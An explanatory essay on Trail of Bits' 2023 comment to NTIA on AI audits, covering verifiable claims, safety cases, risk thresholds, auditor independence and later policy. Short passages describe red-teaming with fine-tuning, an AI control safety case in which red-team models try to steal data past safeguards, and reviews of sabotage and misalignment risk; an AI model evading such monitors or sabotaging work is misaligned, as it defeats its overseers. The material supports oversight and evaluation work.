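# Trail of Bits' 2023 comment to the NTIA on AI accountability

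## The request, the firm and the filing

In American policy debate, AI accountability means making the companies that build and use AI systems answer for what those systems do. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how to achieve this. Trail of Bits, a security firm in New York, replied in June. *Trail of Bits’s Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, by Heidy Khlaaf, argued that the agency's definition of an audit was too narrow. Khlaaf argued that auditors should be independent of the company that built an AI system and should test specific claims about the system in the setting where people will use it. NTIA cited the firm's comment in the conclusions it published in March 2024.

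### What NTIA asked

NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It studies issues and develops policy, but does not license AI products or fine their makers. A request for comment suits that role. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with background and a list of questions, and anyone may respond. When an agency proposes a binding rule, the law requires it to respond to significant objections. A request for comment usually comes well before any rule and carries no such duty. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) (the Request) set a deadline of 10 June, and the agency promised only a report.

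The agency asked which measures could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical, safe and otherwise trustworthy. It called supplying such evidence "assurance". Governments had already begun to require some forms of assurance. The European Union's Digital Services Act required audits of very large online platforms, New York City required bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and the EU's draft AI Act would require companies to check some high-risk systems before deploying them.

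NTIA observed that regulators and scholars used the words "assessment" and "audit" in various ways and "without standard definition". It said that an assessment often meant a company's review of its own system, while an audit often meant "an external review of an AI system at a point in time", carried out "to assess performance against accepted benchmarks".

Khlaaf objected mainly to the mention of benchmarks, which are standard tests whose scores let people compare systems, whatever each system is for. She also complained that the definition left out independence. Read strictly, the passage was less open to attack than she supposed, because NTIA was describing how other people used the word, and the description does include "external". But the agency went on to say that internal or external reviewers might conduct either kind of exercise, and a little later that the team that developed the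 technology might do an internal audit. Khlaaf took the passage as a working definition, and on that reading she had grounds for both complaints.

The Request contains 34 questions under six headings. NTIA asked what audits and certifications are for, whether an audit that verifies a claim should differ from one that checks legal compliance, and whether accountability practices can have any effect without enforceable limits on risk. It also asked practical questions about which records developers should keep, what an audit costs and who should pay for it, and whether rules should go sector by sector or cover all AI at once. The agency used a broad definition of an AI system from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which covers any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives.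 Commenters could answer as few of the questions as they liked.

### Trail of Bits and its author

Trail of Bits has worked in computer security since 2012. Its engineers look for weaknesses in software and help clients fix them. They specialise in fields such as cryptography, malware and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it functions). The firm names Meta and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among its clients.

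Before working on AI, Khlaaf evaluated and verified software for systems in which failure is dangerous, from drones to large nuclear power plants. She led safety audits under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and DO-178C, which covers software in aircraft. In industries like these, a regulator may refuse to let a system operate until its maker has shown, in writing and with evidence, that it is safe enough. Most of what she recommends for AI comes from such industries.

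In March 2023, a month before the Request appeared, the firm opened a practice for machine learning and AI assurance. In the announcement, *We need a new way to measure AI security*, it offered evaluations of the risks specific to a client's system, along with safety and security measures to address them. The firm said it would also build its own benchmarks, mainly for cybersecurity. It released a paper by Khlaaf with the launch, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which adapted the concept of an operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving. An ODD is the set of specific conditions under which a system is designed to work properly.

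Trail of Bits had a commercial interest in how NTIA answered its own questions, because the firm sells outside assessments of AI systems and urged the government to treat such assessments as essential. The filing also relies on the firm's own method. Four of its fifteen footnotes cite the March paper, and Khlaaf is an author of four of the nine works in its bibliography. The filing gives her job title, director of machine learning assurance engineering, but does not mention that the firm had begun to offer these services three months earlier.

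Self-interest does not explain all of the comment's advice, though. Khlaaf wrote that the full procedure from safety-critical industries would be too rigorous for AI applications that are not mission-critical, which shrinks the market for it. She also opposed a general licence for AI, even though licensing could have brought assessors a great deal of work. Her call for independent assessment is the advice that best fits her employer's financial interest, so readers have most reason to want support for it from people who don't sell assessments.

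She was also connected to the Request through a paper she helped to write, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors. NTIA had cited the paper, and the filing introduces her as an author of that work, reference 75. A verifiable claim is a statement about what a system does that is precise enough for evidence to show it false. "Our system flags 95 per cent of fractures in adult wrist X-rays taken at this hospital" is verifiable, whereas "Our system is safe" is too vague.

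NTIA had cited the paper for two of its tools, bounties (note 75) and audit trails (note 84). Bounties are payments to outsiders who find safety, bias or privacy problems in AI systems. Audit trails are records that let an examiner trace what happened in a system's development and operation. In its first question, the agency also asked about audits that verify a claim, but it neither credited the paper with that idea nor based its description of an audit on it. Khlaaf opens by arguing, in effect, that the agency should have done so.

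### The filing

The filing is six pages long, plus a bibliography. Khlaaf retrieved one source on 7 June, three days before the deadline, according to a footnote. She addresses 12 of the 34 questions, some only in part, and groups several together.

| Heading in the Request | Questions | Addressed in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 1–8 | 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 |
| Existing resources and models | 9–14 | 9, 10 |
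| Accountability subjects | 15–19 | 15, 16, 17 |
| Inputs and transparency | 20–23 | 20 |
| Barriers | 24–29 | none |
| Policies | 30–34 | 30 |

Her answers vary greatly in length. She answers question 5, about products built on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, in a single sentence that refers back to an earlier answer. She also gives one sentence to question 15, on how vendors and customers should work together on audits, recommending a 2019 paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield on regulatory markets. Her answers to questions 9, 20 and 30 are far longer, and in them she explains how safety-critical industries already handle the problem.

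Khlaaf did not answer NTIA's questions on barriers, which included trade secrets, obstacles to independent audits and, in question 28, the cost of audits. This is a pity, because Trail of Bits charges for assessments and could have told the agency something about their price. Khlaaf herself, in her answer to question 7, faults AI developers for offering no evidence of what accountability measures would cost them.

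In its own summary of the filing, Trail of Bits picked out five recommendations:

- An auditor should measure a system against verifiable claims about what it is supposed to do in a defined context, and an ODD can describe that context.
- Legislatures, rule-making bodies and regulators should help to set risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which a system is not acceptable for a given use.
- Developers should first adopt established practice in software safety and security, and AI-specific checks can then build on it.
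- Government should regulate AI as an extension of other software, mostly through the rules of each sector, and should not require a general licence.
- Independent bodies, and not the vendors themselves, should assess whether AI systems deserve trust.

The last of these is firmer in the summary than in the filing, where Khlaaf only encouraged NTIA to consider independence as "a pillar of trustworthiness and auditing".

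### The Report

NTIA published its response, the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (the Report), on 27 March 2024, with the law professor Ellen P. Goodman (2024) as principal author. The Report drew on more than 1,440 comments, and an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing on their own behalf. Nearly half of them objected to companies training generative AI on copyrighted works without consent, payment or credit, a subject that Goodman largely left to other agencies.

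About 175 comments came from organisations or from people writing in an institutional role. Roughly 48 per cent of these came from industry, 37 per cent from advocacy non-profits, and 15 per cent from universities and other research bodies. Trail of Bits was therefore one of some 84 industry commenters. The accounting firms PwC and Ernst & Young, which also sell assurance, were among the others.

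Goodman describes accountability as a chain with three links. Companies first produce information about their systems by keeping documents, making disclosures and giving outsiders access. Evaluators then use it to examine the systems through audits or red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their findings lead to consequences, which may come from regulators, courts or customers who take their business elsewhere. Accountability requires all three links. A company that publishes the details of its training data, for example, is not accountable until somebody can act on them. Khlaaf's filing deals mainly with the second link, evaluation, which Goodman had doubts about. In a 2023 article with Julia Trehu, she had coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's performance or risks.

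The Report ends with eight recommendations for the federal government. Three concern guidance. Goodman wants agencies to help write guidelines for audits and auditors, to improve standard disclosures about AI systems, and to advise on how existing liability rules apply to AI and where those rules need additions. Two more concern support, through investment in the people, computing power, datasets and access tools that evaluators need, and through research on testing AI and tracing where content comes from.

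The remaining three recommendations are for regulatory requirements. Agencies should require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems as needed, using existing powers or new ones. The government should strengthen its capacity to address cross-sector risks, for instance by keeping registries of high-risk deployments and of incidents. It should also require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance. The Report had no legal force, so each recommendation depended on others to act.

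It is hard to trace one comment's influence through such a document. Goodman cites comments in footnotes, usually after "See, e.g.", a lawyer's signal for one example among several. Such a citation shows that NTIA read the comment and found it useful as an illustration or as support, but not that the comment changed the outcome. Goodman often cites opposing comments in neighbouring notes. On whether accountability measures should be compulsory, for example, note 50 cites the AFL-CIO, a trade-union federation that wanted mandatory audits, and note 51 cites the US Chamber of Commerce among those content with voluntary ones.

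Goodman cites Trail of Bits in at least three notes, all in the part of the Report on evaluating AI systems: note 181 (page 40), on claims and benchmarks; note 223 (page 46), on a general licence; and note 234 (page 47), on independence. She cites the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, in more than a dozen notes, but the Trail of Bits comment is her only source in notes 223 and 234.

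## Testing specific claims instead of general benchmarks

Before an auditor can test an AI system, somebody has to state what the system is supposed to do. Khlaaf based her objection to benchmarks on this. She wanted auditors to start from a claim that somebody could later be held accountable for, whether about regulation, safety, ethics or technical performance.

A claim must also specify where it applies. Software that finds fractures in adults' wrists may miss them in children's, so the claim that it "finds fractures" can't be judged true or false until its maker specifies which patients it covers. Khlaaf applied the same reasoning to words such as "fair" and "safe". General definitions exist, for instance in the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but in her view these words take on a full meaning only once someone specifies an application and a scope.

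Once there is a specific claim to test, benchmarks can serve as evidence. A score may support the claim, or it may be irrelevant because the benchmark is too narrow or measures something else. Khlaaf objected to auditors who report the score from a widely used test and treat the job as done, but later in the filing she recommended "application-specific evaluation benchmarks".

A month later the firm tightened the requirement when it responded to a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for advice on national priorities for AI. Brown and Khlaaf wrote in *Trail of Bits’s Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI* that a claim must be "sufficiently precise to be falsifiable". This matters because a company can find supporting evidence for almost any vague statement.

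The letter also contains a good example of a misleading test. Language models of the time appeared able to find security flaws in programs, but Brown and Khlaaf reported that the models did no better than random guessing on programs that were not publicly available or discussed online. They concluded that the models had probably memorised published descriptions of the flaws. This finding tells us little about what models can do in late 2026, but a high score may still reflect memory rather than skill if the test questions were in the training data.

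### The operational design domain

Khlaaf proposed using the ODD to set the scope of a claim. She took it from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (the US road-safety regulator), which has a framework for testing self-driving systems. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that most assessments of algorithms ignore such limits and examine a system's general properties. This omission is serious for general-purpose models, which have too many possible uses for anyone to work through the risks. She pointed to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She considered it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first learn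 to test a model for every conceivable task.

Road types and weather are of little use for describing a chatbot, so she drew up five new categories:

- **Application or domain.** She lists 17 fields, including health, law and journalism. A general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, since the same fault can have different causes and consequences in each.
- **Users and agents.** These include the people who use, own or build the system and the people whose data it processes. Developers often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without saying what that person is for, so she lists nine possible roles.
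- **Vector.** This is the part of the system through which a harm arises or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data, the model itself or the user interface.
- **Protected characteristics.** Race, age, disability and similar traits belong here, because many of the known harms of AI fall hardest on particular groups.
- **Assets.** These are things an organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power.

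The assessor picks an application, goes through all the categories and their combinations, and enters each hazard as a row in a table. In one of Khlaaf's entries, developers train a skin-cancer classifier on images that under-represent some groups, and the classifier misses cancers on darker skin. The assessor rates how severe and how likely each hazard is, proposes remedies, and repeats the rating until no undesirable risk remains. Khlaaf conceded that estimating likelihood was an unsolved problem, because a model's designers determine how it learns but not what it learns.

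Snow, in the original, is a condition under which a car might fail, whereas race and assets, in her version, mostly describe who or what might suffer if a system fails. She does not discuss this difference. An audit of a claim also needs a line beyond which nobody should use the system, and an assessor who fills in all five categories will have a thorough list of hazards but may still not have drawn that line.

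### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant and advertises that it "writes secure code". No test could refute this, because the company has not said which code, secure against what, or how often. (The company, the product and all the figures here are invented.)

A testable version might read: "Within the domain below, at most 1 per cent of the assistant's suggestions contain an SQL injection flaw." Such a flaw lets an attacker insert their own commands into a database query.

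| Category | Entry for the invented assistant |
|---|---|
| Application or domain | Database queries in Python, for online shops; no payment systems |
| Users and agents | Professional developers who read each suggestion before accepting it |
| Vector | Suggestions in the code editor; the surrounding code may already contain flaws |
| Protected characteristics | No queries that sort customers by race, sex or age |
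| Assets | The shop's customer records |

The auditor collects 1,000 typical requests from private projects that were not in the model's training data, and security specialists inspect every suggestion. If they find the flaw in 31 suggestions, the rate is 3.1 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 2 and 4 per cent, so the claim is false. A top score on a general programming benchmark would not change this conclusion. A flaw in the assistant's code for a pacemaker would not be counted, because pacemakers are outside the domain.

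A small sample can make a product look better than it is. If exactly 1 per cent of suggestions were flawed, an auditor who checked 300 would still find no flaws about one time in twenty. An auditor who checked 50 would be more likely than not to find none. The claim therefore has to come with a test large enough to show if it is false.

### Capabilities before risks

The company in the example could hardly have chosen its 1 per cent, or known which flaws to look for, without first finding out what its assistant can do. Khlaaf therefore advised evaluating a model's capabilities before assessing its risks. She admitted that this order may seem counterintuitive. Traditional risk assessors can skip the first step because they already know roughly what a pump or a valve does and how it fails, but she wrote that nobody yet fully understood what large language models can do or how they fail.

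Khlaaf had tried this order at OpenAI. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), she, Mishkin and colleagues studied Codex, an early model that wrote programs from descriptions in ordinary English. They found the existing measures unsuitable. One counts the independent paths through a program, which gives some idea of how many bugs to expect but not of how skilled the programmer is. So they graded the difficulty of the request instead. Codex did well when a task involved two or three interdependent variables, struggled with four or more, and failed whenever several processes had to run at once and stay coordinated.

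Khlaaf and colleagues used these results in their risk ratings, which scored severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They rated the hazard of a hostile group using Codex to build a weapons system from a high-level description as 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because, they said, Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Their scheme treats a 1E risk as acceptable once management has reviewed it.

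If the E in that rating rose one step to D, the risk would become "undesirable" and senior managers would have to decide whether to accept it. At 1C, it would be unacceptable and operations would have to stop. The authors expected the risk to grow as the model advanced, so they called for continuous evaluation of its capabilities. Coding models have since improved so much that nobody could reuse the rating today, which is a good argument for the order of work she recommended.

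### Technical and socio-technical assessment

NTIA suggested in its Request that the most useful audits go beyond technical matters to questions of governance and purpose. People in the field call these audits socio-technical because they also cover the people and institutions around a system. Khlaaf agreed that audits should cover these questions but objected to treating technical and socio-technical assessment as alternatives. Engineers run technical tests to support claims about how the whole system behaves, including legal and social claims, so an assessment needs both the tests and the wider review.

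For example, the coding assistant's maker might claim that fewer than one flawed query in a thousand reaches a live shop. To check this, an auditor would have to test the assistant's suggestions and watch the developers who are supposed to catch the bad ones. Khlaaf and colleagues had warned that programmers might come to trust Codex too much and stop checking its work, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel".

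The approach works less well when people disagree about the goal. An auditor can measure how much more often a hiring tool rejects women than men, but people still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable and whether an employer should use such a tool at all. In its Report, NTIA similarly left what counts as problematic discrimination to the law and norms of each field.

### Objections

A company that writes its own claims can write easy ones. The seller of the invented assistant could restrict its claim to projects that contain no flaws, pass the audit and advertise the pass. Khlaaf's approach offers some protection because the scope is written down, so a buyer with messy old code can see that the result does not apply to it. In safety-critical industries, a regulator's goals also limit the choice of claims. For ordinary software, though, the filing has no rule about who chooses the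 claims, and I expect many sellers to choose badly.

Testing specific claims also makes products harder to compare. BSA, a trade group for software companies, warned in a comment quoted by NTIA that audit quality would vary without common standards, because auditors would measure against different benchmarks. Benchmarks for a particular application, which Khlaaf favoured, would partly address this. For example, auditors could test ten coding assistants on the same thousand database queries.

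General-purpose models are harder to assess because they have no natural ODD. Khlaaf proposes assessing each use separately, which is sensible when a hospital or a bank builds a product on somebody else's model. But the work then falls largely on companies that know the use and may know little about the model. NTIA described this gap and the reverse one, in which developers make inaccurate claims because they don't know how customers will use the system. Many people also use a chatbot directly, for whatever comes to mind. Its developer would have to either write and test an enormous number of claims or tell customers that most of their uses are outside the product's domain, and the filing doesn't say which the developer should do.

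The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities, raised a different problem in its own comment to the agency. As NTIA quotes it, ARC considered it "insufficient" to look for dangerous behaviour only under the terms of a system's intended deployment. It wanted testers to attack the model with specialised tools and fine-tuning (further training that changes how a model behaves), and auditors to have the access that a thief would have after stealing the model. In a comment to NIST, Gruetzemacher (2024) traced this kind of testing to cybersecurity and distinguished it from older research that aims to measure progress in AI.

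Khlaaf's method can account for misuse. She wrote that an ODD can help assessors understand how a system might "escape its designated safety envelope", and the weapons hazard in the Codex study did not involve an intended use. A developer could write a claim to suit ARC: "Ten experts with full access and a month of fine-tuning cannot get this model to produce a working computer virus." One success would refute the claim, but a month of failure would support it only weakly, because an eleventh expert might have succeeded.

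ARC has the stronger argument about general-purpose models. Every claim about a model's intended use can be true while the model is still dangerous when misused. That is a reason to write claims about misuse as well, and to give testers enough access to check them. Returning to general benchmarks would not help, because they would miss the same danger.

### What NTIA adopted

NTIA accepted the case for testing claims but also kept the alternative. Section 3.2.1 of the Report names validating claims as one purpose of an evaluation, and note 181 cites Trail of Bits for the view that audits should measure performance against verifiable claims, not accepted benchmarks. The same note cites PwC's proposal that a company's management assert compliance with a standard and an outside firm then check that assertion.

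The agency added two practical arguments that Khlaaf had not made. An audit of a claim can more easily reach a yes-or-no answer, and consumer protection law already provides remedies against false commercial claims. But a company that makes no precise claims gives regulators less to use against it, so unless someone requires precision, it may be legally safer for companies to keep making vague claims such as "secure code".

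Immediately afterwards, NTIA describes evaluations whose criteria don't depend on the company's claims, such as how accurate a system is or whether it discriminates unlawfully. These evaluations address the problem of easy claims more directly, because an auditor can test a hiring tool for racial discrimination even if its maker has said nothing about race.

The list of audit elements on page 48 combines the two approaches. The first element is claim substantiation, which checks whether the system is fit for its purpose and performs as claimed. NTIA notes that this element can stand alone when an audit is only meant to check claims. The second is whether the developer has reduced the risks far enough, as judged by independent evaluators, against "appropriate benchmarks", or both. The remaining elements are data quality, process controls and communication with the public.

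The wording of the first element also differs. Khlaaf's ODD covers the conditions for which the makers designed a system. NTIA asks about its "intended, likely, or actual deployment context", so an auditor would also have to consider how customers actually use the product. This is closer to ARC's position, but NTIA doesn't ask what a determined thief could do.

ARC's evaluation team, which became a separate organisation called METR in December 2023, took its objection further in January 2025. It argued that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before its public release. An ODD written for customers would not cover a developer's own use of an unreleased model.

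METR has also begun to review what developers write about risk. In October 2025 it published a review of a pilot report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on the risk of sabotage by its AI. Two reviews in autumn 2026 each covered one section of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research and development. Having an outsider examine a written argument about one named risk is much closer to what Khlaaf proposed than a table of benchmark scores is. But the developer still writes the document, so the problem of easy claims remains.

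## Who sets acceptable risk and who checks

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, and somebody other than the maker examines the evidence. Khlaaf wanted AI policy to adopt both practices. In the filing, she explained them using the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

### How a safety case works

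Her example is the infusion pump, a machine that feeds drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a set rate. The maker of a new pump usually sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a notification called a 510(k), to show that the pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Khlaaf wrote that the FDA requires a safety case as part of it. That is slightly too strong, because the agency's 2014 guidance on pumps recommends a safety case without making it compulsory. She didn't go through a case in detail, but with some invented contents it would run like this:

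1. The maker states a top claim: "This pump is safe enough to give morphine to adults on a hospital ward."
2. The maker divides that into smaller claims and argues that if they all hold, the top claim holds too. One might be that the pump never exceeds the set dose by more than 5 per cent, and another that an alarm sounds within ten seconds if air enters the line.
3. The maker attaches evidence to each smaller claim, such as bench tests, an analysis of the software and trials with nurses.
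4. The regulator reads the whole case and accepts or rejects it. Good evidence is not enough if the argument has a hole, for example because nobody considered a flat battery.

Khlaaf called this approach goal-based. The regulator sets the safety goals, while the maker chooses how to meet them and remains responsible for the result. This suits a new technology, since the regulator doesn't have to prescribe every test in advance. But the regulator needs staff who can find flaws in a long argument written by people who want approval.

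Khlaaf described two stages for assessing software. Assessors first look at "production excellence", the quality of the design and development process, usually with the help of published standards. An independent assessment of the product follows. Each stage makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, since a careful process can still produce a faulty product and no set of tests covers every situation. For machine learning, assessors probably have to rely more on the second stage because, as she had noted, designers don't determine what a model learns.

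Researchers have since tried to write safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025) imagined an AI agent working inside an AI company and argued mainly that it would not leak sensitive information. To test this, a red team would build models that try to steal data in a realistic test setting and see whether the company's safeguards stopped them. The argument also depends on three other claims: that the red team drew out the model's full ability to steal, that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer extrapolates cautiously from the results.

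Anthropic's risk reports of 2025 and 2026, which METR reviewed, are real documents of a similar kind. They lack the last step in the pump example, because METR can criticise a report but cannot stop a release.

### Who decides what is safe enough

An auditor can't confirm that a pump is safe enough until somebody has decided that 5 per cent over the set dose is tolerable and 20 per cent is not. Without enforceable limits on risk, Khlaaf told NTIA, accountability practices could do little more than hold developers to claims they had already specified. She wanted legislatures, rule-making bodies and regulators to help set thresholds that society accepts. Where no law sets a threshold, she wrote, the public implicitly accepts one chosen by "those with self-interest in the development and deployment" of AI. She made an exception for low-harm uses, where a business could decide for itself.

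As Goodman explained, a technical standard may describe how to measure a risk without specifying how much is acceptable. A company can then comply fully while its product remains unacceptably dangerous, so a separate law has to set the limit. The Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that a standard for bias audits may have to specify how much performance can vary by race or sex, which engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to decide. Goodman agreed with Khlaaf that law is needed, but did not propose a threshold or identify who should set one in any of her eight recommendations.

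A legal limit on the probability of harm would also be hard to enforce where nobody can measure that probability. A regulator can use years of hospital records to estimate how often pumps injure patients, but Khlaaf had conceded that nobody knew how to estimate the likelihood of many AI hazards. Regulators could instead limit what a model is able to do or require particular safeguards, but they would still have to decide which abilities are too dangerous.

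In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued that governments had failed to agree on thresholds for AI, and that AI companies and AI safety organisations had set their own instead. They thought talk of an arms race had made these groups too tolerant of risk, especially in military uses. They wanted foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) used in defence to meet the thresholds that already apply to other defence systems. The accusation against safety organisations is contentious, since many of them want tighter limits on AI than any government has imposed. But the paper describes the outcome that Khlaaf had warned NTIA about two years earlier.

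### Does accountability cost too much?

NTIA also asked whether accountability measures might hold back innovation or American competitiveness. Khlaaf answered with a principle from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The usual version also sets a limit above which a risk is intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

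Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI tool that suggests drug doses, and its errors seriously injure four patients a year. The regulator's ceiling is six. It values each avoided injury at $500,000 and treats a cost of more than three times the benefit as gross. (All the figures are invented.)

| Yearly measure | Cost | Injuries avoided | Value of those injuries | Cost divided by value | Required? |
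|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | $400,000 | 0.5 | $250,000 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Pharmacist checks every large dose | $1.5 million | 2 | $1 million | 1.5 | Yes |
| Second AI tool from another maker | $12 million | 1 | $500,000 | 24 | No |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject all three measures, because each costs more than it saves. ALARP is deliberately weighted towards safety and requires the first two, but it does not require an audit in every case. If the tool planned hospital menus, and an audit avoided one serious injury in 50 years, the same $400,000 would buy a yearly benefit of $10,000. The cost would be 40 times the benefit, and the hospitals could skip the audit.

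Khlaaf used the principle to put the burden of proof on anyone who called accountability a hindrance. She argued that they should be able to show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Nobody could show this for AI, because no law had defined an acceptable level of risk and developers had provided no evidence of what the measures would cost.

This is a good reply to a vague complaint, but it has two weaknesses. The calculation needs an estimate of the benefit as well as the cost, and Khlaaf gave no evidence of how much harm an AI audit prevents. Critics of regulation also worry about useful products arriving late or never, which the table leaves out. If delaying the dosing tool by six months led to 20 injuries it would have prevented, a fair calculation would have to include them.

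Other commenters gave NTIA some information about costs, which Goodman collected in section 3.2.5 of the Report. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the price of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group considered the costs modest compared with those of developing a system. Protofect said costs varied widely with the company's size, the data's complexity and the importance of AI to the product. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said an auditor has to pay for technical, legal and social expertise, data creation and labelling, and computing power.

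The Chamber's range covers the cost of an audit but not the benefit, so it can't settle an ALARP argument. It does suggest that small companies have the most reason to worry. A $500,000 audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $5 million a year, but a thousandth of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. Goodman accepted that audits would burden small businesses more, but concluded that the costs were manageable. Auditors could save money, for example, by building on a company's internal checks or by asking specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data.

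### Why the checker should be independent

The auditor in the table comes from outside the hospitals and the company that made the tool. Khlaaf supported her complaint about NTIA's definition of an audit by citing the safety standard IEC 61508, which defines one as a "systematic and independent examination" of whether a company's safety procedures follow its plans, work in practice and suit their objectives.

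The quotation supports her on independence, but it concerns auditing procedures, whereas she wanted an audit to test claims about the system. Under IEC 61508, an audit of procedures may form part of a wider safety assessment. The standard also allows different degrees of independence. For less dangerous functions, the assessor may work for the same company, provided they are independent of the project.

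Goodman took up the point in section 3.2.4 of the Report, in words very close to Khlaaf's:

| Point | The filing | The Report |
|---|---|---|
| Public trust | "Independence allows the public to trust in the accuracy of the results" and in the "integrity" of the outcomes | Independence is "crucial to sustain public trust in the accuracy and integrity of evaluation results" |
| Other fields | Independence is "crucial to established auditing practices in other fields" | Independence is "foundational to auditing in other fields" |

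The Report's sentence cites only Trail of Bits (note 234). This is the clearest sign that the filing influenced the text, but it is weaker evidence that it influenced NTIA's policy, because other commenters made the same case. In the Report's previous sentence, Goodman quotes the IEEE, an engineers' association, which called it "a clear conflict of interest" to let developers certify their own software. The IEEE's support matters because Trail of Bits sells independent assessments.

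Goodman also saw value in self-assessment, because a company's own staff have better access to the system and internal methods were more mature than external ones. BSA, the software trade group, warned that companies would not look as hard for problems if they had to publish their internal assessments. Goodman concluded that companies should assess themselves, but that this was "unlikely to be sufficient".

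In the glossary in Appendix A, Goodman sided with Khlaaf on the definition of "audit". The Request had allowed for internal audits, but she wrote that the Report would use the word only for independent evaluations, citing academic work on auditing language models. In the next note, 397, she cited Trail of Bits a fourth time, for the idea that an audit may simply verify claims.

### Who pays, and who is qualified

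A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, who will want to be hired again. Some commenters therefore warned Goodman that an auditor could meet every formal test of independence and still be "captured" by the client. Data & Society, a research institute, recommended finding other funding for audits. Khlaaf did not discuss who should pay, which is a serious gap because the filing treats independence as a main basis for trust.

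Financial auditing has the longest experience of this problem. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's books, as proof that auditors have a reputation to protect. The case is at least as good an argument that reputation isn't enough, since it didn't stop the firm from approving the books. ForHumanity, a non-profit that provides AI audit services, wanted to take the definition of independence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the scandal, and to make auditors legally liable for false assurance. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an auditor's independence depends partly on what other services it has sold the client in the previous 12 months.

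Strict rules of this kind worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. The research group GovAI told NTIA that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models, and Anthropic said that talent was concentrated inside private laboratories. If a rule excludes everyone who has recently worked for the industry, few qualified people may remain. Goodman recognised that looser rules would produce more auditors but possibly worse audits. Standards were also scarce, and several industry groups said it was premature to require outside audits before there was a settled way of doing them.

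The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, objected to the Report's overall direction. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), the center's analyst Hodan Omaar said that businesses should hire more AI developers, engineers and integrators, not "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing technology. They probably do adapt faster, but a company can also ignore a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient, and Omaar's short statement doesn't address that.

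### From recommendation to law

Goodman recommended independent evaluations of high-risk AI "as needed". She doubted that the government could yet require audits of every high-risk system, because there were too few auditors and methods, and she suggested delaying some requirements. She also expected that a requirement would help the auditing profession grow. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) left out "as needed" and said that agencies should require independent audits of high-risk AI.

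No federal law has done so, but Illinois has followed much the same plan, including the delay. On 6 July 2026 it became the first state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The yearly audits begin in 2028, and a company that fails to commission one faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

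PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* says that New York requires a single audit. However, a law firm's analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), says that neither New York's nor California's law on frontier models requires any audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* deals with part of the capture problem. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, so the hope of being hired again could still influence the auditor's findings.

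The Act defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in one incident, but sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. Each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, and the auditor checks that the developer complies with it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says in *Show Your Work* (2026) that the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". Illinois has adopted Khlaaf's advice on independence but left developers to set the thresholds, as she had feared.

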